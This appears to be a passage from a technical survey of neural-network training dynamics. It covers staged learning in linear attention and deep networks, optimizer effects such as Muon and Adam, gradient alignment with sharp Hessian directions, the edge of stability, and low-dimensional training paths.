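Attention layers combine information from different positions in a sequence, such as the words of a sentence. They are central to language models, which can often work out a task from examples in their input without any change to their weights, an ability called in-context learning. *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2025) studies how linear self-attention acquires this ability for linear regression. Each sequence contains N pairs of a vector x and a number y = w·x, with a new random w for every sequence, followed by a final vector x_q whose y the model must predict.

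In the simplest version of the model, each head has a key vector kᵢ, a query vector qᵢ and a single value weight vᵢ. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, write its prediction as

ŷ = Σᵢ vᵢ (c·kᵢ)(qᵢ·x_q), where c = (1/N) Σₙ yₙxₙ.

Suppose a head points along a direction in which the inputs have variance λ, and its value, key and query weights all have size a. For long sequences, their gradient flow equations reduce to

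da/dt = λ²a²(1 − λa³).

Near zero this is the runaway growth of the quadratic case, and the wait before a head learns a direction is about 1/(λ²a(0)). Starting from a = 0.01, a head takes about 100 units of time to learn a direction with variance 1 and about 6,400 to learn one with variance 1/8. The heads therefore become active one by one, and the loss falls in steps. Zhang, Singh and colleagues find that the number of points where the gradient vanishes grows exponentially with the number of directions. Ten directions, each either learned or not, give 1,024 combinations.

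These stages depend on how the model stores its weights. Many theoretical studies merge the key and query weights of a head into one matrix. Zhang, Singh and colleagues show that training then has only two fixed points and that the model acquires the ability abruptly. A single merged head can express the whole solution, so there are no simpler solutions for training to pass through first.

When the key and query matrices are separate and have higher rank, both mechanisms occur. Heads still become active one at a time, and within each active head the product of the key and query matrices behaves like a deep linear network and learns its modes in sequence.

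Practical attention layers use softmax, which turns the scores of the different positions into positive weights that sum to one. *Training Dynamics of Multi-Head Softmax Attention for In-Context Learning* (2024) analyzes a single softmax layer that learns several regression tasks at once. During a warm-up phase, the head with a slight initial advantage on a task gradually takes over that task, and eventually each task has its own head. Small initial differences between heads therefore determine which head learns which task, as in linear attention.

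### The first escape in deep nonlinear networks

The calculations above cover only one or two layers. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (Rawal and DeWeese, 2026) derives how long a network of any depth takes to leave the origin. It assumes that the network has one output and a smooth nonlinearity σ with σ(0) = 0 and a positive slope at 0, such as tanh or GELU (a smooth relative of ReLU).

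In a deep linear network, the difference between the squared sizes of neighboring layers stays constant. Rawal and DeWeese show that in a nonlinear network this difference changes at a rate that depends on zσ′(z) − σ(z). For tanh at z = 0.1, this expression is about −0.0007, less than 1 percent of the unit's output. The difference therefore stays almost constant until the network moves away from the origin.

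Let the first r layers start at a small scale ε and the others at ordinary size, and let Γ be the length of the average of yx over the data. The escape time is then of order

- 1/Γ for r = 1,
- ln(1/ε)/Γ for r = 2,
- 1/(Γε^{r−2}) for r = 3 or more.

If all the layers are small, these waiting times are the same as those of deep linear networks. The new result is that the number of small layers determines how the wait grows as ε shrinks, while the total depth changes only the constant. In a ten-layer network with two small layers, the wait grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε, whereas if all ten layers are small, halving ε multiplies the wait by 256.

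Rawal and DeWeese tested the formula on images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, with artificial targets and with class labels. They set the unknown constant for each set of targets from one measurement, and the formula then closely predicted the escape times at other initial scales and on the other data set. The predictions also held for stochastic gradient descent.

Rawal and DeWeese also asked whether a target made of several nonlinear features produces several stages. During the first escape, it does not. With one output, the correlation between inputs and targets is a single vector. The network's response grows along that vector, so its overlaps with all the features rise together in fixed proportions. A linear network with one output behaves the same way, because its data have only one mode. Rawal and DeWeese leave open whether the features separate later. Their theory requires Γ to be positive,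 which excludes the target (β·x)² − 1 discussed earlier, because its average correlation with x is zero.

ReLU networks need a different method, because the slope of ReLU jumps at zero and no linear approximation works there. In *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot study escape directions, along which the weights can grow away from the origin in a straight line. They prove that in the fastest such direction, the largest singular value of layer ℓ exceeds every other by a factor of at least ℓ^{1/4}, up to a constant that depends on the data. This guaranteed factor doubles between layers 16 and 256. The ReLUs also have less effect in deeper layers, so the later layers are nearly linear.

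The proof relies on the fact that, for a given total size of the weights, a layer transmits less signal when its input is spread over several directions than when it lies along one. Fast growth limits how much signal the whole network can lose, so in a very deep network most layers must carry nearly rank-one signals. Once the signal is nearly rank one, it stays that way in all later layers.

The early layers can be exceptions. Bantzis and colleagues give an example with eight points on a circle, alternating targets and three weight matrices. The fastest escape direction with rank-one matrices has a speed of 0.414, but a direction with a rank-two first matrix has a speed of 0.5. In their simulations, wider networks were more likely to find the faster direction.

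For the circle data, the constants in the theorem could also mean that its guarantee starts only at about layer 1,400. But Bantzis and colleagues saw the pattern in a six-layer network that they trained on MNIST from small weights. After the first escape, one singular value dominated every layer, most clearly in layers four to six, and a second one emerged toward the end of training. The experiment therefore supports a much stronger tendency toward low rank than the theorem guarantees.

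### ReLU networks as sets of linear networks

The theories of the first escape describe only the beginning of training. For some simple tasks, Jarvis and colleagues describe a ReLU network's training from start to finish by matching it to a gated deep linear network, a linear network with gates that switch units on or off for each input. Every ReLU network can be matched this way, because ReLU multiplies the value entering a unit by either 1 or 0. The match simplifies the problem only if a few gating patterns cover all the inputs. Each pattern then defines a pathway, a linear network that trains only on the inputs for which it is active, and the modes of those inputs set its learning speed.

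Their smallest example has four inputs. The first two coordinates are each 1 or −1, and the label y depends on whether they are equal. The third coordinate is Δy. If Δ is positive, the third coordinate alone determines the label, so a linear boundary is enough. A network could use one pathway for inputs with positive labels and another for inputs with negative labels. The first two coordinates then cancel within each pathway, and the mode strength is Δ/2. The network could instead use a separate pathway for each input, with a mode strength of √(2 + Δ²)/4.

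The two strengths are equal at Δ = √(2/3), or about 0.82. In simulations with 128 hidden units, the ReLU network always followed the faster arrangement. At Δ = 0.5, the strengths are 0.25 and 0.375, so the network learns the four inputs separately even though a linear boundary would be enough. A ReLU network thus tends to learn the solution it can learn fastest, which is not always the one that looks simplest.

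A second task requires the network to list an object's properties in one of three contexts. Here the ReLU network matched a gated network with four pathways, one that is always active and three that are each active in two contexts. With a second hidden layer, the pathways emerged in stages. The always-active pathway aligned with the data around epoch 500 and the other three only around epoch 12,000, with some variation between runs.

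This is good evidence that the mechanism of deep linear networks can operate inside a nonlinear network. But in most of these examples the gates are constant from the start, and the tasks were chosen for their clear structure. Jarvis and colleagues acknowledge that a gated network with very many pathways would be as hard to interpret as the ReLU network it copies.

### Later stages and smooth loss curves

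Researchers have proved more about the first escape from a saddle than about what follows. Abbe, Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023) go further in *SGD Learning on Neural Networks*. They prove that, for certain targets and under technical assumptions about how stochastic gradient descent runs, a two-layer network learns the relevant input coordinates in sequence, moving from saddle to saddle. They conjecture that the training time grows as d^{max(leap, 2)}, where d is the number of inputs and the leap is roughly the largest number of new coordinates that the network must learn at once. For inputs of 1 and −1, the target x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ has leap 1, because each term adds only one coordinate. The target x₁x₂x₃ alone has leap 3, so under the conjecture it would take about 1,000 times longer to learn than the first target when there are 1,000 inputs.

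*Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) approximates the whole sequence of plateaus and drops in the loss when two-layer networks train from small initial weights. During each plateau, inactive neurons turn toward the direction that would most help lower the loss. When one becomes active, the active neurons quickly adjust and the loss drops. The method predicts the order, timing and size of these drops.

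Bantzis and colleagues conjecture that each later stage of learning in a deep ReLU network raises the bottleneck rank, the smallest number k for which the network's function can pass through a k-dimensional intermediate layer. To prove this, they would need to show that nearly rank-one layers stay that way until the next saddle. In linear networks, an exact balance between neighboring layers ensures this, but ReLU networks generally have only a weaker balance. Clear stages may require depth as well as small weights, since the plateaus in their experiments were more distinct with six layers than with four.

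Ordinary random initial weights are often too large to produce clear plateaus. Zhang and colleagues found that as the initial scale increases, the plateaus gradually shorten and the path stays farther from the saddles. At intermediate scales, their networks still learned solutions of roughly increasing complexity, even when the plateaus were hard to see.

The training loss of large models usually falls smoothly, which is consistent with learning in stages because many overlapping stages can produce a smooth curve. For example, a two-matrix linear network might have modes with target strengths 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, each starting at 0.001. The first four modes are half learned at times 3.5, 6.2, 8.7 and 11.0, and they take 2.2, 4.4, 6.6 and 8.8 units of time to rise from 10 to 90 percent of their targets. From the second mode on, each rise takes longer than the time between that mode's halfway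 point and the next mode's, so the stages overlap and no clear plateaus separate them.

The drops also become smaller. The first mode accounts for 61 percent of the initial loss, the tenth for about 10 percent of the loss that remains when the network learns it, and the hundredth for about 1 percent. Either overlapping stages or lazy training could therefore produce a smooth loss curve. To tell them apart, researchers would have to track individual modes or units, which these studies did only in small networks.

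### How Muon and Adam change the stages

Most of this theory describes gradient descent, but developers normally train large models with other optimizers. Adam has long been the usual choice, and Muon, introduced in 2024, has become a common alternative. DeepSeek used Muon to train its large language model DeepSeek-V4. For each weight matrix, Muon averages the gradient over recent steps and sets all nonzero singular values of the average to approximately 1. Dragutinović and colleagues analyze a simplified version without the averaging, called spectral gradient descent.

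In a decoupled linear network with two matrices, each layer's strength in every mode then grows at the same constant rate. A mode that starts near zero has strength t² at time t, until it reaches its target s at time √s. The table compares this with gradient flow for the three modes used earlier. Gradient flow starts from 0.001 and the spectral method from zero. The two columns use different units of time, so only the order and spacing within each column are comparable.

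| Mode strength | Half learned under gradient flow | Half learned under spectral gradient flow |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.04 | 1.41 |
| 1 | 3.45 | 0.71 |
| 0.25 | 11.0 | 0.35 |

The weakest mode now finishes first, and the network never passes near the intermediate saddles. Until that mode finishes, the weights move in a straight line, so their path is one-dimensional. But each matrix changes along all the modes at once, so its change no longer has low rank.

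Dragutinović and colleagues prove a similar result for linear attention when the initial weights align with the input directions. All heads grow together, and each finishes after a time proportional to λ^{−1/3}. A direction with variance λ = 1/8 takes only twice as long as one with variance 1, whereas under gradient flow it would take 64 times as long.

Adam divides each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients, so its steps don't shrink near a saddle the way gradient descent's do. This should shorten the plateaus, but how it affects the order of learning depends on how the modes relate to individual weights. If each mode has its own weights, Adam moves all the modes at similar speeds, much like Muon. If every weight contributes to many modes, the strongest mode largely determines the direction of each weight's step and can still emerge first. Dragutinović and colleagues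 offer no theory for Adam and include it in only some of their comparisons.

They tested Muon on images of handwritten digits with an added bright pixel whose position also revealed the label. A convolutional network trained with stochastic gradient descent relied mainly on the digit's shape for longer, while one trained with Muon began to use the pixel earlier. When they made the pixel brighter, Muon had the advantage, because the pixel was then the stronger feature and gradient descent learned it first. Learning in stages therefore helps generalization only when the strongest feature is also the useful one.

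In another experiment, a linear network had seven kinds of input and seven kinds of output that all shared one hidden layer. Training covered only 14 of the 49 input-output pairs. With stochastic gradient descent, the network also gave correct outputs for the other 35, and the shared 64-by-64 matrix had a rank of about 4, the dimension of the underlying task. With spectral gradient descent, the network fitted the training pairs equally well but failed on the others, and the matrix had a much higher effective rank.

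A two-layer softmax transformer showed a similar difference. It learned to count around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. When trained with stochastic gradient descent, it relied mostly on one head and also handled steps of −2, which were absent from its training data. When trained with Muon, it used its heads more evenly and did poorly on steps of −2.

Presenting the data in a planned order did not remove Muon's disadvantage, but making the weights learn in a planned order helped, which supports the idea that the order of learning itself matters. However, all these models were small, and Dragutinović and colleagues note that stochastic gradient descent is too unstable at large scale for a direct comparison.

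## Whether gradient steps lie in the directions of highest curvature

In theories of deep linear networks and fixed kernels, the directions of training follow from the data, the initial weights and the architecture. Gur-Ari and colleagues instead described these directions using the curvature of the loss. They found that the gradient soon lies almost entirely along the few directions in which the loss curves most sharply, and concluded that learning may happen in those directions. Later experiments confirmed that the gradient aligns with them, but contradicted the idea that learning happens there.

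### The case for a tiny subspace

When a network learns to sort inputs into k classes, its Hessian usually has about k large positive eigenvalues and many close to zero. The eigenvectors of the k large eigenvalues span the dominant subspace, and the directions perpendicular to it make up the bulk subspace. The number of large eigenvalues depends on the labels. When Gur-Ari and colleagues relabeled the MNIST digits as odd or even, only two were large.

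They mainly measured the share described earlier, f_top = ‖g_top‖² / ‖g‖², where g_top is the part of the full-batch gradient g in the dominant subspace. They trained a fully connected network, a convolutional network and ResNet-18 with stochastic gradient descent (SGD). In each case, f_top started small and quickly rose to nearly 1.

Computing eigenvectors is expensive, so for a wider range of cases they used a cheaper measure that needs only the product of the Hessian H and the gradient:

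overlap(g, Hg) = gᵀHg / (‖g‖ ‖Hg‖).

This value is close to zero for a random vector in the whole weight space and is estimated at about 0.87 for a random vector in the dominant subspace. The table gives averages over the last 1,000 steps of training.

| Data | Model and training | Mean overlap |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Softmax regression (no hidden layer) | 0.96 |
| MNIST | Fully connected, larger batches | 0.97 |
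| MNIST | Fully connected, random labels | 0.86 |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional, random labels | 0.86 |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional, trained with Adam | 0.89 |
| Noisy sine curve | Fully connected, regression | 0.99 |

A high overlap is weaker evidence than a high f_top that the gradient lies in the directions of highest curvature. A gradient along any single eigenvector with a positive eigenvalue has an overlap of 1, even if that eigenvector is in the bulk and its eigenvalue is tiny. Gur-Ari and colleagues therefore also plotted f_top for many of these cases.

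They also found that the dominant subspace turns slowly. After about 100 steps, it overlapped substantially even with much later versions of itself, while the span of the next ten eigenvectors changed quickly. Liao and Kyrillidis (2026), in *Understanding the Subspace Stabilization of the Hessian and Gradient Covariance Matrix*, point out that two nearby checkpoints can have similar subspaces just because the weights have hardly moved, so they divide the change in the subspace by the distance between the checkpoints. By this measure, in two small networks with ten classes, only the span of the top nine eigenvectors was consistently stable. In a convolutional network with batch normalization, even that span was unstable, although the ordinary overlap between checkpoints stayed close to 1.

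Liao and Kyrillidis show that the nine-dimensional stable subspace is almost exactly the span of the differences between each class's average gradient and the overall gradient. The ten differences sum to zero when weighted by class size, so they span at most nine dimensions.

Gur-Ari and colleagues inferred from their measurements that learning may happen in the dominant subspace. A small step against the gradient lowers the loss by about η‖g‖². If nearly all of ‖g‖² comes from g_top, a step along g_top alone should lower the loss by nearly as much. They illustrated this with softmax regression on two classes, with all the inputs in each class at a single point. For inputs with d coordinates, the model has 2d weights, and the loss is exactly flat in 2d − 2 directions, so the gradient always lies in the span of the other two. But this example assumes that the bulk contains nothing to learn.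 They also warned that training with g_top alone might change the Hessian or make the dominant subspace start to rotate.

In some simple models, training moves the weights toward the dominant subspace. *Spectral alignment of stochastic gradient descent for high-dimensional classification tasks* (2023) proves this for SGD on two classification problems. The alignment occurs even when SGD produces a poor classifier, so alignment alone does not indicate successful learning.

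### Training with only one part of the gradient

Song, Ahn and Yun (2025), in *Does SGD really happen in tiny subspaces?*, tested the inference. They trained a fully connected network on 5,000 MNIST digits, a convolutional network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and a transformer on 1,000 sentences from film reviews. Once a running average of ‖g_top‖/‖g‖ passed 0.95 (about 90 percent of the gradient's squared length), they switched to keeping either only the part of each update in the dominant subspace or only the part in the bulk. They recomputed the dominant subspace at every step to keep it up to date.

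The training loss stopped falling when only the dominant part of each update was kept, whereas with only the bulk part it fell as well as under ordinary SGD, even though this discarded most of each update. At the switch, the convolutional network had reached only about 53 percent training accuracy and the transformer about 69 percent, so both still had much room to improve.

The alignment also depended on random batches. When Song and colleagues switched from SGD to full-batch gradient descent with a small learning rate, the share of the gradient in the directions of highest curvature quickly dropped to nearly zero. When they switched back, it returned just as fast. Yet the two methods followed nearby paths through weight space. A small random displacement can therefore greatly change the direction of the gradient while barely changing the path of training.

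### A steep valley with a gently sloping floor

Song and colleagues explain this with a loss that has only two weights:

L(x, y) = ½(1000x² + y²).

The loss 500x² + 0.5y² has curvature 1,000 along x and 1 along y, so x is the dominant direction and y is the bulk. At x = 0.01 and y = 1, the gradient is (10, 1), and 99 percent of its squared length lies along x. But the x term contributes only 0.05 to the total loss of 0.55. Removing the other 0.5 requires moving along y.

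To imitate random batches, each step uses either L + 100xy or L − 100xy, chosen at random. The two average to L, but the choice adds noise of ±100y to the x component of the gradient and ±100x to the y component. The table shows the effect of one step from (0.01, 1) at Song and colleagues' learning rate of 0.0001.

| | Along x | Along y |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 10 | 1 |
| Contribution to the loss | 0.05 | 0.5 |
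| Change in loss, step without noise | −0.0095 | −0.0001 |
| Average change in loss, step with noise | +0.0405 | −0.0001 |

Gur-Ari and colleagues' argument is correct for a single step without noise, since moving along x then lowers the loss about 95 times as much as moving along y. But moving along x can lower the loss by at most 0.05 in total. With noise, x keeps fluctuating around zero by about 0.023 while y is near 1, which gives a typical gradient of 23 along x. If only x were trained, the loss would stay above 0.5. Training only y halves y about every 6,900 steps.

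Without noise, x shrinks by a tenth at every step. From a start at (1, 1), the gradient along x falls below the gradient along y after 66 steps, when y has fallen by less than 1 percent. This matches what Song and colleagues saw in networks under full-batch training. They suggest that the loss near the training path resembles a valley with steep walls and a gently sloping floor. Noise pushes the weights a little way up the walls, where the gradient points mostly back down to the floor. When the updates in their experiments kept only the dominant part, the weights hardly moved from the switching point, as expected in such a valley.

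Deng, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Suspicious Alignment of SGD*, derive the learning rates at which this happens for quadratic losses in many dimensions. Suppose a direction has curvature λ and noise variance κ², and the weights are a distance c from the minimum along it. For that one direction, their condition for the loss to fall on average is

η < 2λc² / (λ²c² + κ²).

In the example, the learning rate limit is about 0.00002 along x and 1 along y. Any rate between these values raises the loss along x and lowers it along y.

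Deng and colleagues also predict that, when training starts from large weights, the share of the gradient in the dominant directions first falls, then rises and levels off. If the noise is equal in all directions and the steps are small, the final share is roughly the sum of the dominant eigenvalues divided by the sum of all eigenvalues. With 50 dominant directions and 450 bulk ones, that gives 36 percent if the dominant eigenvalues are 5 times as large as the others and 92 percent if they are 100 times as large. The share therefore reflects the curvature and the noise, and we can infer little from it about where learning remains to be done. Their explanation of the projection experiments applies only while the loss is well above its final level. Near convergence, the bulk directions can become less stable than the dominant ones.

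*Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (Dimlioglu, Topollai and Choromanska, 2026) gives more direct evidence about the noise. It studies a method in which several copies of a network train separately for a few steps and then average their weights. The copies start each round with the same weights, so they differ only because they train on different random batches. They moved apart mainly along sharp directions, and a few dozen recent differences between the copies captured much of the gradient's dominant part. Here too, training stalled when updates used only the dominant part, but using only the bulk part closely matched normal training.

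### Oscillation at the edge of stability

The alignment can also appear without noise if the learning rate is large. On a one-dimensional loss ½Sx², gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies x by 1 − ηS at each step. If the curvature S exceeds 2/η, x changes sign at every step and grows in magnitude. One might therefore expect a network's sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of its Hessian, to stay below 2/η in any successful training run.

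*Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) describes a cycle that typically occurs instead. The sharpness rises past 2/η, the weights begin to oscillate along the top eigenvector, and the loss temporarily rises. Then the sharpness drops below 2/η and the oscillation shrinks. The cycle repeats, keeping the sharpness near 2/η while the loss falls over the long run. Researchers call this regime the edge of stability.

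A Taylor expansion shows why the sharpness drops. If the weights swing between w + xu and w − xu, where u is the top eigenvector of the Hessian, the terms proportional to x average to zero. The average loss is then about L(w) + ½x²S(w), where S is the sharpness, so larger oscillations push training more strongly toward lower sharpness. Theorists have not explained why the sharpness rises before it drops.

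The two-weight example also shows how training can make progress in this regime. At η = 0.002, which is exactly 2 divided by the curvature along x, x keeps jumping between 0.01 and −0.01. The gradient starts out ten times as large along x as along y, but only the movement along y lowers the loss, and y halves about every 350 steps.

Song and colleagues repeated their projection experiment in a full-batch run on MNIST with η = 0.1. The gradient aligned with the dominant subspace when the sharpness reached its threshold of 20. Training again stalled when they kept only the part of the gradient in that subspace and continued normally when they removed it. They found the same with sharpness-aware minimization, a method that computes each gradient at a nearby point where the loss is higher.

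Lowell (2022), in *There is a Singularity in the Loss Landscape*, had reached a similar conclusion from single full-batch steps on CIFAR-10. With AlexNet, a convolutional network, and a learning rate of 0.001, a step along the top nine eigenvectors raised the loss by 0.0064 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.0133. A step in the bulk lowered it by 0.0014 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.0007. At the smallest learning rate, steps along the top directions lowered the loss more on average, by 0.0012 against 0.0001, but they varied so much that some must have raised it. Lowell also found that the number of directions at the edge of stability was one less than the number of classes, in tests with two, three, five and ten classes.

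Averaging over the oscillations leaves a smooth path, which Cohen and colleagues model with a differential equation they call the central flow. The central flow is gradient flow confined to the region where the sharpness is at most 2/η. In their experiments, it accurately predicted the average path of full-batch training for a variety of networks. *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) gives a non-rigorous derivation of the same equation as a limit of gradient descent. Ordinary gradient flow follows a different path once training reaches the edge of stability.

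### Momentum and Adam move farther in the bulk

With momentum, each update combines the current gradient with earlier ones, so it can point in a different direction from the current gradient. Adam also rescales each coordinate. Song and colleagues therefore measured each method's effective learning rate in the dominant and bulk subspaces, which is how far the method moves the weights along the part of the gradient in that subspace, divided by the size of that part. For plain gradient descent, this rate is η in both subspaces. The table gives averages over the first 1,000 full-batch steps of training a transformer on film reviews.

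| Method | Learning rate setting | Effective rate, dominant | Effective rate, bulk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.01 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| Gradient descent with momentum | 0.01 | 0.0070 | 0.0828 |
| Adam without momentum | 0.001 | 0.0325 | 0.4672 |
| Adam with momentum | 0.001 | 0.0004 | 2.6639 |

Methods with a higher effective rate in the bulk also trained faster. Song and colleagues used a momentum of 0.9, so each earlier gradient counts 0.9 times as much as the one after it. A constant gradient therefore adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 times its size, while one that changes sign at every step shrinks to 1/(1 + 0.9), or about half. The measured factors, 8.3 in the bulk and 0.7 in the dominant subspace, are fairly close to these extremes.

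Lu, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Momentum Acceleration in River-Valley Loss Landscape*, find that momentum hardly changes the speed along the valley floor, because they scale each new gradient by 1 − β, where β is the momentum coefficient, which removes the tenfold increase. In their analysis, momentum helps by damping the oscillations, which raises the largest usable learning rate by a factor of about (1 + β)/(1 − β), or 19 for β = 0.9. When they trained a small language model on children's stories, the largest usable learning rate followed this relationship for SGD with momentum and showed a similar trend for Adam.

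The valley picture also explains a common learning-rate schedule for language models, in which the rate stays high for most of training and drops sharply at the end. According to Lu and colleagues, the high rate moves the weights quickly along the valley floor but keeps them bouncing between the walls, which hides some of the progress. Lowering the rate stops the bouncing, and the loss falls quickly.

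Gur-Ari and colleagues' overlap of 0.89 for Adam therefore describes its gradients, not its steps. Marjankowska, Modugno and Barucca (2026), in *Characterizing Optimizer-Dependent Training Dynamics Through Hessian Eigenvector Displacement and Localization*, also examined the steps. In a small network on MNIST, the alignment of Adam's updates with each of the top three eigenvectors stayed below 0.1. The leading eigenvector gradually settled under SGD, but under Adam it kept changing until it was almost unrelated to its earlier direction. The dominant subspace as a whole may have changed less, since individual eigenvectors can turn within it.

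### The dominant part keeps training stable

Zakarin and Singh (2025), in *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions*, tested removing the dominant part from the start, which might seem best if only the bulk part lowers the loss. They found two limits to this approach.

Dominant updates are useful at the very beginning of training. When training on MNIST switched to dominant-only updates after 30 steps, the loss kept falling until about step 50, and bulk-only training was slower during this phase. With later switching points, the results agreed with those of Song and colleagues.

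The other limit is stability, because bulk-only training often diverged at larger learning rates. The sharpness kept rising instead of leveling off, and the gradients grew. This fits the edge-of-stability account, in which oscillation along the sharp directions pushes the sharpness back down. Bulk-only training removes movement in those directions, so it loses this correction.

With small learning rates, bulk-only training usually reached about the same test accuracy as SGD. For a convolutional network at a learning rate of 0.01, SGD scored 54.8 percent, and removing 1, 10 or 20 dominant directions gave between 52.8 and 54.4 percent. Removing five gave only 35 to 38 percent, so the method was unreliable even at a small learning rate. When Zakarin and Singh varied the weight of each part, more bulk movement lowered the training loss, but test accuracy was highest with relatively more weight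 on the dominant part.

Keeping both parts but scaling them differently works better. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this on a small transformer in *BSFA*. Scaling the dominant part by factors from 0.1 to 3 hardly affected training speed, though larger factors caused sudden jumps in the loss. Tripling the bulk part made training much faster, but tripling both parts made it diverge. When they halved the dominant part and quadrupled the bulk part for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the network matched in 50 epochs the accuracy that ordinary training reached in 200. For language models with 72 and 134 million parameters, an approximate version of the method was about twice as fast as the AdamW optimizer. According to *AMUSE* (2026), several other recent optimizers also amplify movement along the valley floor or damp oscillations between its walls.

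### What the dispute means for the two theories

The fixed-kernel theory and the theory of deep linear networks both predict that a network trained in small steps will mostly leave the dominant subspace, so neither requires the path to lie in it.

For half the squared error, the Hessian is JᵀJ plus a term that contains the errors and the second derivatives of the outputs. In a lazy network that second term is small, and JᵀJ has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the kernel JJᵀ. The sharpest directions therefore belong to the components that the network learns fastest, and the gradient along them soon vanishes. If the initial error is equal in the two strongest components that Jacot and colleagues computed for MNIST, the gradient along the stronger one starts out 6.5 times as large as along the weaker one. By time 100, it is one-thirteenth as large.

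Deep linear networks behave similarly for a different reason. In the earlier example with modes of strength 4, 1 and 0.25, the two stronger modes have curvatures of 8 and 2 while the network learns the weakest one. The curvature along the direction in which the weakest mode grows rises only from −0.25 to 0.5. The path therefore has only three dimensions, but its last and longest stage lies outside the sharpest directions. Near each saddle, the escape direction has negative curvature, so it cannot be one of the directions with the largest eigenvalues.

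The edge of stability is a greater problem for both theories because they mostly rely on gradient flow, which does not oscillate. It is also evidence against a fixed kernel, because for squared error the sharpness is close to the kernel's largest eigenvalue once the errors are small. A fixed kernel would keep that eigenvalue constant, so a steady rise in sharpness toward 2/η means that the eigenvalue is growing.

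The projection experiments do not show that training is high-dimensional. In a network with 90,000 weights and ten classes, the bulk has 89,990 dimensions, and useful movement could occupy two of them or thousands. *A Systematic Analysis of a Small Optimal Subspace for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) therefore ranks Hessian eigenvectors by how much of the gradient lies along them, rather than by their curvature. With noisy training, this ranking could still select the sharpest directions, because they often contain most of the gradient.

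The experiments also do not rule out successful training in other small subspaces, such as those extracted from the path of an earlier run. The term "bulk" can be confusing here because *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) uses it for a different subspace, in which training fails.

The method used to find a small subspace also affects which directions it contains. Zhou, Wang and colleagues estimate the dominant subspace by principal component analysis of recent updates, which works because the updates vary most along the directions in which the weights oscillate. Over a short stretch of training, the same analysis can therefore pick out directions in which the weights move back and forth with little net movement.

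## Whether whole training runs stay near a low-dimensional surface

A direction that dominates a short stretch of training may matter little over a whole run. Researchers have tested whether whole runs are low-dimensional by comparing the predictions of many networks, training networks inside small subspaces, and analyzing saved weights. The answers differ for predictions and weights, and depend on whether researchers choose the subspace before or after training.

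### Many networks follow similar paths of predictions

Networks of different sizes have different weight spaces, but one can compare their predictions on the same images. *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold* (Mao, Griniasty and colleagues, 2023) compares predictions across 2,296 training runs on CIFAR-10. The runs covered six architectures with 0.3 to 44 million weights and varied the optimizer, learning rate, batch size, weight decay, data augmentation and random initialization. The researchers saved each network at about 70 points during training, which gave 151,407 snapshots.

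A snapshot assigns ten class probabilities to each of 50,000 training images. The ten probabilities sum to one, so nine are free, and the snapshot is a point in a 450,000-dimensional space. Mao and colleagues measure how far apart two snapshots p and q are by averaging

−ln Σ_c √(p_c q_c)

over the images. This is the Bhattacharyya distance. It is zero if the two networks give identical probabilities. An untrained network that gives every class a probability of 0.1 is at a distance of 1.15 from the correct labels.

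To find how many dimensions the snapshots occupy, they use a relative of principal component analysis. They put all the pairwise distances in a table, subtract the row and column averages, and compute the eigenvectors. Each eigenvector supplies one coordinate for every snapshot, and its eigenvalue Λₖ measures how much that coordinate contributes. Some eigenvalues are negative because these distances don't fit ordinary geometry. Differences along those coordinates reduce the distance between two snapshots instead of increasing it. All the coordinates together reproduce every distance exactly. The quality of a map that keeps only the d largest is its explained stress,

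1 − √(Σ_{k>d} Λₖ² / Σₖ Λₖ²).

Three coordinates explain 76 percent of the stress and 50 explain 98 percent. For predictions on test images, the figures are 63 and 95 percent. In a smaller experiment on ImageNet, with 792 snapshots from three architectures, they are 84 and 96 percent. Three dimensions therefore give a good rough approximation of the networks' paths, but the paths don't lie exactly on a three-dimensional surface.

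The runs share a start and an end, which makes some similarity inevitable, so Mao and colleagues also compared them partway through training. They matched snapshots by progress, which is the distance covered along the shortest path from uniform predictions to the correct labels. Training usually starts near uniform predictions. At equal progress, networks of the same type (convolutional, fully connected or attention-based) were about 0.1 apart on average. Architecture explained most of the differences between paths, followed by optimizer and batch size. A large residual network took a similar route to a small one but got farther with the same number of updates. Networks that had first learned random labels soon joined the usual route when they trained on the correct ones.

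None of the networks followed the shortest path, along which every image improves at the same rate. They may have deviated because they learned easy images before confusing ones. Yet the leading coordinates also represent the shortest path well, so Mao and colleagues infer that ordinary gradient methods, which don't follow that path, are not the direct cause of the low dimension.

### An explanation from linear models

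*An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks*, a follow-up by Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2025), examines whether the low-dimensional surface arises from the data. Linear classifiers trained on the same images traced a similar surface. Coordinates computed from the linear models alone represented the full collection of snapshots almost as well as coordinates computed from the full collection, though they represented the deep networks somewhat less well.

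The researchers then analyze linear regression with more weights than examples. The errors on the training set follow

rₜ₊₁ = (I − αK)rₜ,

where α is the learning rate and K contains the correlations between the training inputs. This is the fixed-kernel equation with finite steps. They assume that each eigenvalue of K is smaller than the one before by a factor e^{−c}, so a larger c means a faster decay. Image pixels, text features and sound recordings all have eigenvalues that fall off roughly in this way. They then apply principal component analysis to the errors from many runs with different random initial weights.

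Most of the variance has two sources. One is a path that all the runs share because of the targets, and its variance falls quickly from one component to the next. With 50 examples and c = 0.2, the researchers' bound limits the eleventh component of this shared path to about 6 percent of the largest, and in their experiments the components fell about twice as fast as the bound requires.

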